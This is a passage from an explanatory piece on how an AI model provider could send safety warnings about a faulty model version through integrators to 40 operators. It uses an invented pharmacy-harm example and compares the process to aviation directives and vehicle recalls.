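| Evidence | One customer spent a night in hospital. Without added instructions, version 3 understated the danger in 90 of 300 tries | Security advisories |
| Do today | Send questions about A and B to a pharmacist or nurse. If you have neither, block them and refer customers to their own pharmacist | Directives that limit use |
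| Test | Run the attached question through your own product at least 100 times | Directives that require inspection |
| Past cases | Search everything M has produced since 2 March for both medicines, including brand names. Contact anyone who may have relied on a bad answer | The Yakima clinic's return to its earlier patient |
| Pass on | If you sell a product that contains M, forward this within two days. Tell us how many customers you wrote to and how many replied | Recall reports |
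| Reply by 14 September | Not affected, precaution in place, or still checking | VEX statements and recall counts |

The 300 clean tries suggest that version 4 gives the bad answer less than 1% of the time, but they don't prove that it is safe, so the warning lists it as "not known to be affected".

The provider could correct a warning by reissuing it under the same number. EASA did this with the A320 when it replaced its emergency directive with one that clarified the instructions and offered alternative ways to comply. The provider can therefore send the first version before it fully understands the problem, which is useful because a model's makers may never find the exact cause of an error.

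Responding to the warning takes a good deal of work for an operator such as the bank, whose help desk almost never hears about medicines. The bank could run one search, find nothing, and reply "not affected". The provider should telephone the pharmacies that haven't replied before it telephones the bank. When parts for faulty Takata air bags ran short, NHTSA similarly gave priority to the cars at greatest risk.

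### Following the warning to the 40 operators

Suppose again that each message has an 80% chance of getting through one link in the chain. Setting a reply date lets the provider and the integrators see who hasn't answered and try once more, which raises the chance to 96% (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) if the two attempts are independent. Suppose also that, among the operators of downloaded copies, two subscribe to notices on the download page and two others run tools that check their component lists against published warnings.

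| Operators (invented example) | Route | Reached by one message | Reached with a reminder and matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 direct customers | Email from the provider | 16 | 19 |
| 12 behind an intermediary | Provider to integrator or cloud host, then to the operator | 8 | 11 |
| 8 with downloaded copies | Download page or matching tools | 0 | 4 |
| Total | | 24 | 34 |

If 80% of the operators reached then act, about 27 are safer, compared with 19 after a single message. Most of the improvement comes from the reply date, which takes almost no effort to add. The reminder would help less if the first message failed for a lasting reason, such as being sent to the address of someone who has left.

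The 12 include the pharmacy chain where the harm occurred. It knows about one customer, but until it receives the warning it has no reason to search for others.

About six operators still receive no warning, and four of them run downloaded copies. One of those four might have trained M further, renamed it and kept no record of where it came from, so neither the operator nor a scanning tool would match it to the name in the warning. The provider would not know how many operators it had missed. It might count 30 replies from the 32 operators it can trace through contracts and report a completion rate of 94%, although the true figure for all 40 would be lower. Vehicle recall rates can mislead in the same way when untraceable vehicles are left out of the total.

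If the provider wrote only to current users of version 3, it would also miss an operator that switched to version 4, or to another company's model, in August. That operator's files may still contain version 3's errors, so the provider should write to everyone who has used version 3 since its release.
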